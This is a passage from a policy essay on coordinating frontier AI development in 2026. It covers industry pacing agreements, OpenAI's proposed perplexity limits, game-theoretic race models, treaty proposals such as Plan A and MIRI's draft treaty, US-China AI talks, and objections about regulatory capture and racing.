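In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed an industry step between embedded evaluators and global coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limit "the rate of unchecked AI progress". *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how such an agreement might use capability checkpoints. For example, if a model could exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain specified alignment certifications before developing or deploying it further. Companies could also limit training compute, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI.

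Amodei believes some of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons, whereas Altman said OpenAI could start without an antitrust exemption. They may have had different measures in mind, since a company can decide on its own to admit evaluators, but a common limit on training requires an agreement between competitors.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed such a limit on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published his principles for legislation. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were vastly beyond people's understanding. They therefore want limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing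 each in a series of capability thresholds. They write that shared standards would keep the more cautious companies from falling behind.

They suggest measuring perplexity alongside other evaluations. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well it predicts the tokens that actually follow, and lower is better. If the model gives the *n* correct tokens in a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its log-perplexity is −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

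Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published some of the company's figures eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The third column below shows them converted, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
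| A later OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Transformative capabilities he cannot specify |

Pachocki concedes that nobody could be sure beforehand which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity, but this uncertainty is also his best argument for using the measure. Evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of, and models soon reach the top score on most tests, but a limit on perplexity could stop developers before an unforeseen capability appeared. He wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. He does not propose a number for the limit.

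He also lists four weaknesses. The first is that companies train and test their models on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. An evaluator with access to several companies' models could reduce these problems by running the same secret text through each one and calculating its score per character.

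Perplexity also does not measure progress made after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, although reasoning models improved greatly in between. A perplexity limit would barely have restrained OpenAI in those years. A company that reached the limit today could keep making its models more capable through later training.

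The other two weaknesses concern what a score means. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects small improvements in perplexity near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. If so, a small mistake in setting the limit would matter much more there. Altman and Brockman do not explain how to compare a perplexity score with human intelligence, though their first principle depends on that comparison.

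Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A conditional commitment needs several of those details, but Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes. They also complain that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Publishing its perplexity figures lets rivals see some of OpenAI's progress, but OpenAI will see theirs only if they publish comparable figures too.

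## The case for an international agreement

A national law does not bind foreign developers, the strongest of which are in China, so they could take the market from developers that comply, as in the two-developer example. Countries also compete for military power, so a government that fears falling behind may refuse to pass such a law. Supporters of an international agreement therefore want the countries that host frontier developers, for now mainly the United States and China, to adopt the same limits at the same time.

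In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, argues that a treaty has to cover the whole world because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. He also thinks that if American companies simply race ahead of China, they will have only a couple of months to solve the safety problems.

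A country that is ahead can pause briefly on its own without being overtaken. In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's advances. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to absorb, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. But if the leader only slows down, by capping its monthly risk or by waiting before using each new model for research, as Amodei proposes, its own chance of causing a catastrophe falls while the worldwide chance rises. The follower can then draw level when both countries' systems are already very capable. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, but they show that a careful country does not always make the world safer by acting alone.

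### Why two countries might race at a loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a reason why two governments may not slow down without a treaty, even if both fear a catastrophe. If a failed system would ruin both countries whichever of them built it, neither protects itself by letting the other go first.

Suppose the first country to deploy superintelligent AI wins a prize worth 100 and the other gets nothing. Building the system costs 10. There is a 50% chance that it goes catastrophically wrong, in which case each country loses 200. In the paper's model, the value of the technology also changes over time, but the mechanism is the same. The table shows one country's expected result.

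| | It deploys first | Its rival deploys first | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe costs each country 200 | −60 | −100 | 0 |
| Catastrophe costs each country 2,000 | −960 | −1,000 | 0 |

Deploying first gives 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, which is a smaller loss than the 100 the country would lose by letting its rival go first. So both race, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. A catastrophe ten times worse would not change this choice, because it reduces both results by the same amount. If *V* is the prize, *I* the cost of building, *p* the probability of catastrophe and *D* the damage to each country, deploying first gives (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* − *I* and going second gives −*pD*. The difference is (1 − *p*)*V* − *I*, which does not depend on *D*. The paper calls the conditions under which countries deploy despite expecting to lose the "suicide region". It argues that smaller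 disasters that serve as warnings would not stop the race either, since the winner would still take everything.

This reasoning assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. The paper discusses another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two players choose before the race begins. Mutual restraint is stable in that model if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. This is the stag hunt that Carlsmith describes. The same is true in the example, where a country that is sure its rival will wait gets 0 by waiting and −60 by deploying, so it waits.

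Carlsmith's warning about actors who do not believe in the danger applies here too. If a country puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, deploying while its rival waits gives 80 − 40 − 10 = 30, which is better than 0. In this example, deploying breaks even at a 30% chance of catastrophe. Two governments that disagree about the risk could therefore sign the same treaty, but the one that thinks the risk is low would comply only if it expected the other to detect a violation and respond.

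The paper suggests that the winner could share the prize. In the example, if the winner had to give the other country 40% of the prize, each would get −80 whether it deployed first or second, so neither would gain by hurrying. This is difficult because it relies on a country with a decisive advantage keeping its promise after winning. The paper's other remedy is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, but this is hard to apply to governments because no court can reliably collect damages from a major power.

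### Plan A

The most developed proposal is Plan A, which Larsen and co-authors at the AI Futures Project published in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a detailed scenario, which the group describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

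The two governments reach their agreement in 2029. Other countries that control major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain join later. Each country regulates its own companies and the others check that it does so, without a global regulator, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary by the careers charity 80,000 Hours of its interview with Kokotajlo.

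Each side then declares its compute. Kokotajlo argues that this is feasible because about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that are hard to hide. Inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and developers may train models only at audited sites, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a member of the team, calls "whitesites". Other auditors work in the chip factories and check that new chips go to these sites. The aim is for each government to know that it can inspect at least 98.5% of the other's chips. A country with 10 million chips could then hide at most 150,000.

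Consumer devices are a possible gap in an agreement. A government would need perhaps 5 to 10% of the world's computers to build a rival AI project from such devices, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that it could not do this secretly. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, Plan A would have governments cap and trade it, redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI, or both.

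The countries also make their AI research transparent to each other. Development continues until 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and then the two countries pause until 2040. This gives safety researchers five years to study systems that match the best human experts but are not yet far beyond them.

Finally, under Plan A, if the agreement breaks down, the compute that each side has added since the agreement is destroyed, so that neither keeps the benefit. Each country could give its rival a kill switch for its new data centres, or build them where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. In 80,000 Hours' example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada.

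The equipment for all this is cheap. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data centre would cost 0.1 to 1% more, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data centre. Most of the alignment tax under Plan A is the extra ten years people would wait for any benefits superintelligence might bring.

Governments may object more to the loss of secrecy and control. Each would have to let its main rival inspect its most valuable data centres, and would perhaps have to switch some of them off. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites work by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also threaten a country's security. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* suggests that a five-year pause would be hard to sustain. Fixing the restart date in advance could also weaken the agreement, because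 each side would have less to lose by cheating as the date approached.

### Stopping sooner or for longer

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the full text of a stricter example treaty, with commentary and a plan for introducing it in stages. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips, checks how people use them, and limits both large training runs and research that would advance dangerous capabilities. People could keep using today's AI systems.

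The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations and requires monitoring of those above 10^22. Training today's frontier models takes about 10^27, a thousand times the limit, so frontier training would stop as soon as the rule took effect, whereas Plan A lets AI improve for another six years after the agreement. The draft also has no restart date and would stay in force until developers could build superintelligence safely. This makes the alignment tax much larger than under Plan A and its end much less certain, but it suits people who think that systems at the level of top experts would already be too dangerous.

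Plan A's team considered and rejected a complete and permanent pause, which they call Plan S. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, they expect such a pause to collapse within a few years or decades, after which the race would resume, perhaps between more hostile governments. A pause would also give secret projects more time to succeed. Supporters of the two plans agree on most of the mechanisms, especially counting chips. They disagree about whether people can learn to control more capable AI while building it gradually, which the history of treaties cannot settle.

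### Ozone and missiles

That history is more useful for judging whether rivals can keep an agreement at all. No world government can force a country to stay in a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing. According to Scott Barrett, this means countries must find it worthwhile both to take part and to comply.

In a simple example, ten countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 2.5, and each cut is worth 1 to every country. No country will cut alone, since it would pay 2.5 to gain 1. If three countries sign a treaty, each gains 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. None of them wants to leave, because the other two would then lose by continuing, so they would stop and the country that left would gain nothing. But a fourth country gets 3 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining, so the treaty stays at three members, although each country would gain 7.5 if all ten joined.

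Now suppose members restrict trade with outsiders, and each member's restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.5. If four countries have joined, a fifth gets 4 − 2 = 2 by staying out and 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 by joining, so it joins. Each later country has an even stronger reason to join, so the treaty needs four members before the rest will join on their own.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, worked partly in this way. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, and it took effect only after countries responsible for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Poorer countries got more time and, from 1990, money to help them switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

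Similar trade restrictions are possible in AI. Only a few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so a coalition that included their home countries could refuse to supply outsiders. Few countries are involved, which also helps. In Barrett's terms, an agreement between two leading powers is easier to keep than an agreement among ten, because each of the two knows that the agreement will end if it leaves.

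An AI agreement would resemble the Montreal Protocol less in its costs and benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion for costs of $21 billion, and that cutting the chemicals would have paid for itself many times over even if no other country did the same. Chemical companies also expected to have substitutes. Nobody yet has a safe substitute for superintelligence, and governments disagree about whether the danger is real. Continuing to develop AI might also give a country a great deal of power over its neighbours, whereas continuing to make the old refrigerants gave it little.

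The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, did concern military power. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of these missiles, sent inspectors to check the lists, and stationed inspectors outside one missile factory in each country. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Plan A's declarations, counts and factory auditors are much like the treaty's lists and inspections.

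But both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have decided a war, whereas a hidden AI project might be decisive. Missiles also have one purpose, while the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a dangerous model, so inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as where they were. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile. It also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. An agreement between two AI powers could face the same complaint if a third caught up.

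### What companies and governments have done

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government, appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They worried most that recursive self-improvement would outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the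 signatories he had spoken to wanted the ability to slow down later with a third party's support, not a pause.

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. That is a good objection to a purely American slowdown, but the letter calls for an international effort. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". They could, but a company that stopped alone would leave its rivals racing. Other critics suspected large companies of trying to shut out smaller ones. Some leaders of these companies did not want limits. On the day Zhao signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

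Governments have moved more cautiously. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to regular exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

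An incident channel could require some of the same institutions as a treaty, though it does not impose an alignment tax on any developer. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system that makes major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules could provide the American system if Congress passed them. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the dialogue to also prepare joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities, along with ways to verify compliance.

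Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Three days before the meeting, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

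UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave 27 November as the date of the next US-China dialogue on AI. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, listed shared risk levels and rules for reporting incidents among the likely topics. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

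In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), published three days before the planned meeting, Gilad Abiri proposed that the Chinese and US governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. An agreement on that would be the first result of the talks to make developers in both countries bear a safety cost.

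## The case against relying on coordination

Laws, industry agreements and treaties all depend on rivals accepting the same burden. Some critics expect this coordination to fail and want safety methods that add so little burden that no coordination is needed. Others think the rules would mostly protect the large companies asking for them, that restraint would let less careful rivals take the lead, or that developers would do little with the extra time.

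People often combine these objections. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account, David Sacks responded to a proposed AI regulator in August 2026 by saying that "China's gonna win if we do this". Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, also said the result would be "pure regulatory capture", meaning that companies would make the regulator serve their own interests. The objections need separate answers, because a rule could favour large companies without helping China, or help China while being perfectly fair to American start-ups.

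### Coordination will fail, so safety must be cheap

The case against relying on coordination is that rivals will never agree to bear a large alignment tax, so researchers should make the tax small enough for each developer to accept out of self-interest. Few people state the argument this strongly, but many accept its premise. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports industry insiders' view that the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. According to Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still thought in January 2026 that others would go ahead regardless. Jan Leike has also warned that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive.

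A method that lowers the alignment tax can reach developers whom no agreement reaches, including those who don't believe in the danger. In the two-developer example, A gains 2 by not paying the tax if B pays and 3 if B does not. Suppose researchers find a method that lowers the tax by 3.5. If B pays, A now gets 11.5 by paying and 10 by not paying. If B does not pay, A gets 5.5 by paying and 5 by not paying. Both developers therefore pay, as they did when the expected fine was 4, but nobody has to inspect or trust them. InstructGPT is a real example, since users preferred its answers to those of the raw model.

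Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "Race to the Top", relies partly on the same mechanism. Anthropic publishes its safety methods and other companies adopt them. In Part 2, Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example therefore encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He also considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

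Whether coordination will fail is still uncertain. On 12 September the four biggest laboratories, which rarely agree, endorsed slower development within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But endorsing a slowdown requires no sacrifice, and eleven weeks later VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement. The evidence so far favors pessimism about coordination, though eleven weeks is a short time for a legislature to act.

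A stronger reply is that developers still need restraint even when safety methods carry a low alignment tax. A developer can adopt a method only once someone has invented it, and a careful company loses time waiting for that. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that get safety progress for free. Faster safety progress makes it easier for them to hold back. But if the risk of disaster is low enough, both may still race past the safety threshold, even when safety advances almost as fast as they can develop, because the extra profit from more capable models outweighs a small chance of losing everything.

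The objection depends on how large the alignment tax will be at its peak. If it is 1%, most developers will probably accept it without a treaty, and the effort of negotiating one would be better spent on research. If it is 100%, methods that reduce it will help but are unlikely to be enough on their own. Leike expected today's techniques to stop working on stronger models, which is a reason not to rely on the low figures measured so far.

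### Rules protect incumbents

Sacks renewed his charge of regulatory capture after Amodei published Part 2. He wrote that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan, especially when their product was a single family of models. But he said the plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses increasingly use, as VandeHei and Allen report.

Suppose a required assessment costs $2 million per model. A laboratory that earns $20 billion a year from one model family would pay 0.01% of its revenue. A small firm that adapts a separate model for each of 50 customers, and earns $500,000 from each, would owe $100 million on revenue of $25 million. It would have to close, and its customers might well go to the laboratory. Real bills can be much larger. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture,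 a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Anthropic chose to spend this money, but few start-ups could afford such arrangements if a law made them standard.

According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Ben Horowitz and Cory Doctorow, critics with very different politics, have both warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their rents, the profits they owe to a lack of competition. Horowitz co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and so has money at stake. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) had already called bad government policies the greatest threat to small technology companies. Doctorow is a writer and activist who campaigns against technology monopolies. Others object to the industry's own agreements. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley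 and Rao, 2026) calls the large companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

Sacks also denies that the leading companies need new rules to slow down. In a post of 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length, he tells Anthropic and OpenAI that they have a duopoly at the frontier and can simply "go ahead" and slow down. He adds that they have a commercial reason to, because customers want predictable models and a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to lawsuits. This is an argument against licensing and antitrust exemptions, but not against coordination. Sacks himself suggests that the two companies agree not to build superintelligence, which would raise the usual problems of cheating and of outsiders catching up. Lawsuits, as noted earlier, are a weak deterrent against the largest disasters.

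Exempting small companies directly answers the argument about fixed costs, and most current proposals do this. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei's five principles apply to companies at or near the frontier. The June framework has the compute and financial tests described earlier, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that Anthropic wants these criteria reviewed at least once a year. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* reports that the full licensing scheme in the FRONTIER Act would apply only above very large thresholds for revenue and AI spending. The firm with 50 custom models would have no obligations under any of these rules.

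However, the regulator could later narrow an exemption by moving its thresholds. The first analysis of the FRONTIER Act that Mowshowitz saw raised this objection, while conceding that the bill would not kill open-source AI. Congress could prevent this by fixing the thresholds in the statute, but they would then go out of date. There is also a safety objection to exempting small firms. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. The exemption that best answers Sacks therefore leaves some of the danger not covered by the law.

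The kind of burden a rule imposes also matters. Audits and paperwork favour large companies, but a limit on capability can do the opposite, because it stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. In the restrained outcome of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firm in front waits while the firm behind keeps racing. An incumbent that wanted only to protect its position would do better to ask for expensive audits than for a cap on its own models, but Amodei has asked for both.

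Amodei's motives are a poor guide to the effects of the rules he supports. After Sacks first accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy" in October 2025, Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on long experience of corporate spin to judge that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were not faking their fears. He may well be right, but sincere people can still write rules that suit their own company. To settle the accusation, one needs to know how much compliance costs, which firms bear that cost, and whether fewer firms enter the market afterwards. Whether antitrust officials would accept an agreement between the leading companies is a separate legal question.

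### Restraint hands the lead to less careful rivals

Many supporters of the Trump administration's AI policy want the United States to win first and regulate later, if at all. In January 2025 Trump issued an executive order that treated existing AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership". In Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also accused authoritarian regimes there of using stolen AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but it never took effect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects these statements and similar ones from companies, including OpenAI's 2025 warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

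The best version of the argument is compatible with taking the dangers of AI seriously. It starts from the claim that whoever builds the most powerful systems first will gain a large and perhaps lasting advantage. An American law would slow only American developers. If the Chinese government then built such systems first, the world would face the same technical dangers, and a government with fewer checks on its power would control the technology. On this view, the United States should get far enough ahead to set the rules, then use some of its lead to work on safety.

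Approval delays can quickly erase a lead. Sacks calls the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle licensing offices known for their queues, and says that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and approval delays each new generation of models by two months. If American developers cannot use a model to build the next one while they wait, their lead is gone after three generations. If they can use it internally, they lose sales but much less of their lead. Sacks's objection therefore applies more strongly to Part 2 than to the June framework, which covers only deployment.

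Amodei agrees with part of this argument, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei wants to keep export controls on AI chips and backs three bills in Congress to do so. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is even larger than Amodei does.

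Abiri rejects more of the argument for giving up safety rules to gain speed. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". It rests on the belief that an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, and he questions whether it would improve national security. His first objection is that leads do not last, because AI capabilities spread quickly. According to his figures, based on a 2025 Stanford report, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He argues that giving up safety rules to gain a lead makes no sense if the lead disappears within months.

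He also doubts that regulation slows companies much, because clear rules reduce uncertainty. He cites a 2017 review of environmental regulation by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found generally small effects on competitiveness. He argues that deregulation would make a country less secure even if it did speed up companies. It would help the country's enemies with cyberattacks and disinformation now, spread the ability to make biological weapons later, and eventually lead governments to deploy systems that nobody can control.

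The last of these points is the strongest. Winning is worth little if the winner cannot control what it has built, and the plan to regulate later depends on a government that has spent years racing deciding it is far enough ahead to stop. But if a rival can close a gap within months, a country has little to gain by racing and also little time to slow down before the rival overtakes it. *Agreements Have a Clock* found that a leader who slowed down alone could even raise the worldwide risk. Short leads are therefore a better argument for an agreement with China than for an American law on its own.

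Abiri's evidence on innovation is also weaker than it looks. A car maker that spends a little more on clean engines than its competitor loses a few sales, but supporters of racing believe that the second country to build superintelligence could lose everything. The gap he measured may have changed too. According to Sacks, Anthropic and OpenAI now claim that AI's growing role in its own development is widening their lead.

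That claim is also a problem for Sacks, because if the lead is growing, the United States has more room for precautions than his prediction of a Chinese victory implies. The argument depends on how long a follower needs to catch up, how many months a rule would delay developers, and whether China would slow down too. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement.

### Delay buys little if safety research stands still

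The remaining objection applies even if every developer complies. If they all pause for two years and resume knowing no more about alignment than when they stopped, they will have postponed the danger, along with any medical advances AI might have brought, and will face the same choice again.

Amodei once held this view. In his September essay, he recalls that when people called for a pause in 2023, he always asked what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world, deceive people in any significant way or carry out cyberattacks. He writes that studying their alignment problems would have been like trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He was arguing that safety researchers need capable models to study, so pausing too early would stop their work too.

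*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a formula for how long a pause must last for safety to catch up with capability. Let *D* be how far capability is ahead of safety, measured as the time developers would need to cover that distance at full speed, and let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of that full speed. A complete pause closes the gap after *D*/*g*. With a gap of six months, the pause must last a year if safety advances at half speed and five years if it advances at a tenth of full speed. If safety does not advance, the gap never closes. In this model, existing systems remain dangerous during the pause until safety catches up.

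Amodei now answers his old question differently, saying that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used them to advance alignment. He believes current models offer almost endless insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. But he gives no measurement of how fast alignment research is moving, and Mowshowitz complains that he never explains why he thinks safe AI is achievable. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe the companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. That supports the claim that safety is behind, but is little evidence of how quickly it could catch up.

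However, a developer that slows down can speed up safety research by moving people and computers into it. Anthropic did some of this when it postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Mynavi News reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. This doesn't guarantee results, since an engineer who is good at making models faster may take months to become useful in alignment research.

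Delay can also make the world safer without any progress on alignment. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it so alarmed cryptographers that they formed an emergency review group. If a future model found a practical attack, each month before its release would give cryptographers time to replace the weak standard. Amodei adds that society needs time to debate how people should use the technology.

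Someone would still have to decide when developers had waited long enough. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he prefers "pacing" to "pause" as an aim. If he is right, it will be hard to tell whether a delay has narrowed the gap between capability and safety. Evidence is needed on how much alignment research improves when developers stop advancing capabilities and give alignment researchers more staff and compute. Anthropic's postponement is a small test of this, because the company says it will wait longer if its security and alignment work has not improved enough by January, though so far only Anthropic judges what counts as enough.

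## When is it in a developer's interest to pay? Models and experiments

Both sides of the argument about coordination are guessing what a self-interested developer will do. Economists have built models to calculate its best choice from a few conditions, such as how much it gains by being first, how much of the danger it would bear itself, and how soon it can see what its rivals are doing. In 2026, researchers also published experiments in which people and language models played a simplified AI race.

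Later models often start from *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which each developer decides once how much safety to give up for a better chance of finishing first. Suppose two equally capable teams compete for a prize of 100. If one of them skips its safety tests, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, but a win then carries a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves both teams with nothing. Its expected payoff rises from 50 to 64, while the careful team's falls to 20. If both skip the tests, each can expect only 40, which makes this another prisoner's dilemma.

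Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied how compute prices and safety subsidies affect this kind of competition. A government can raise the price of compute without inspecting anyone's safety work, but a higher price makes both safety and capability research more expensive. The effect on safety therefore depends on which one a developer cuts. A subsidy for safety work lowers the alignment tax directly, at the public's expense.

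### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Real companies can change speed when they see what their rivals are doing. So can the two profit-seeking firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, and they can do it at any time. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. The safety threshold stands for the state of alignment research, or for how well institutions have prepared. It rises at a steady speed *g*, less than 1, whatever the firms do.

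No disaster can happen while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may happen at any moment, and the risk may increase the further the firm goes past it. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, and this is the only harm the firms consider. If they also counted harm to the public, they would be more willing to hold back.

Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at a rate α while it races and shrinks at a smaller rate β while its rival races. Suppose α is 40% a year and β is 20%, and the safety threshold rises half as fast as the firms can advance, so *g* is 0.5. If both firms race, each one's profit grows by 20% a year. If both slow down to the speed of the threshold, that growth falls to 10%. If only one slows down, its growth falls to zero.

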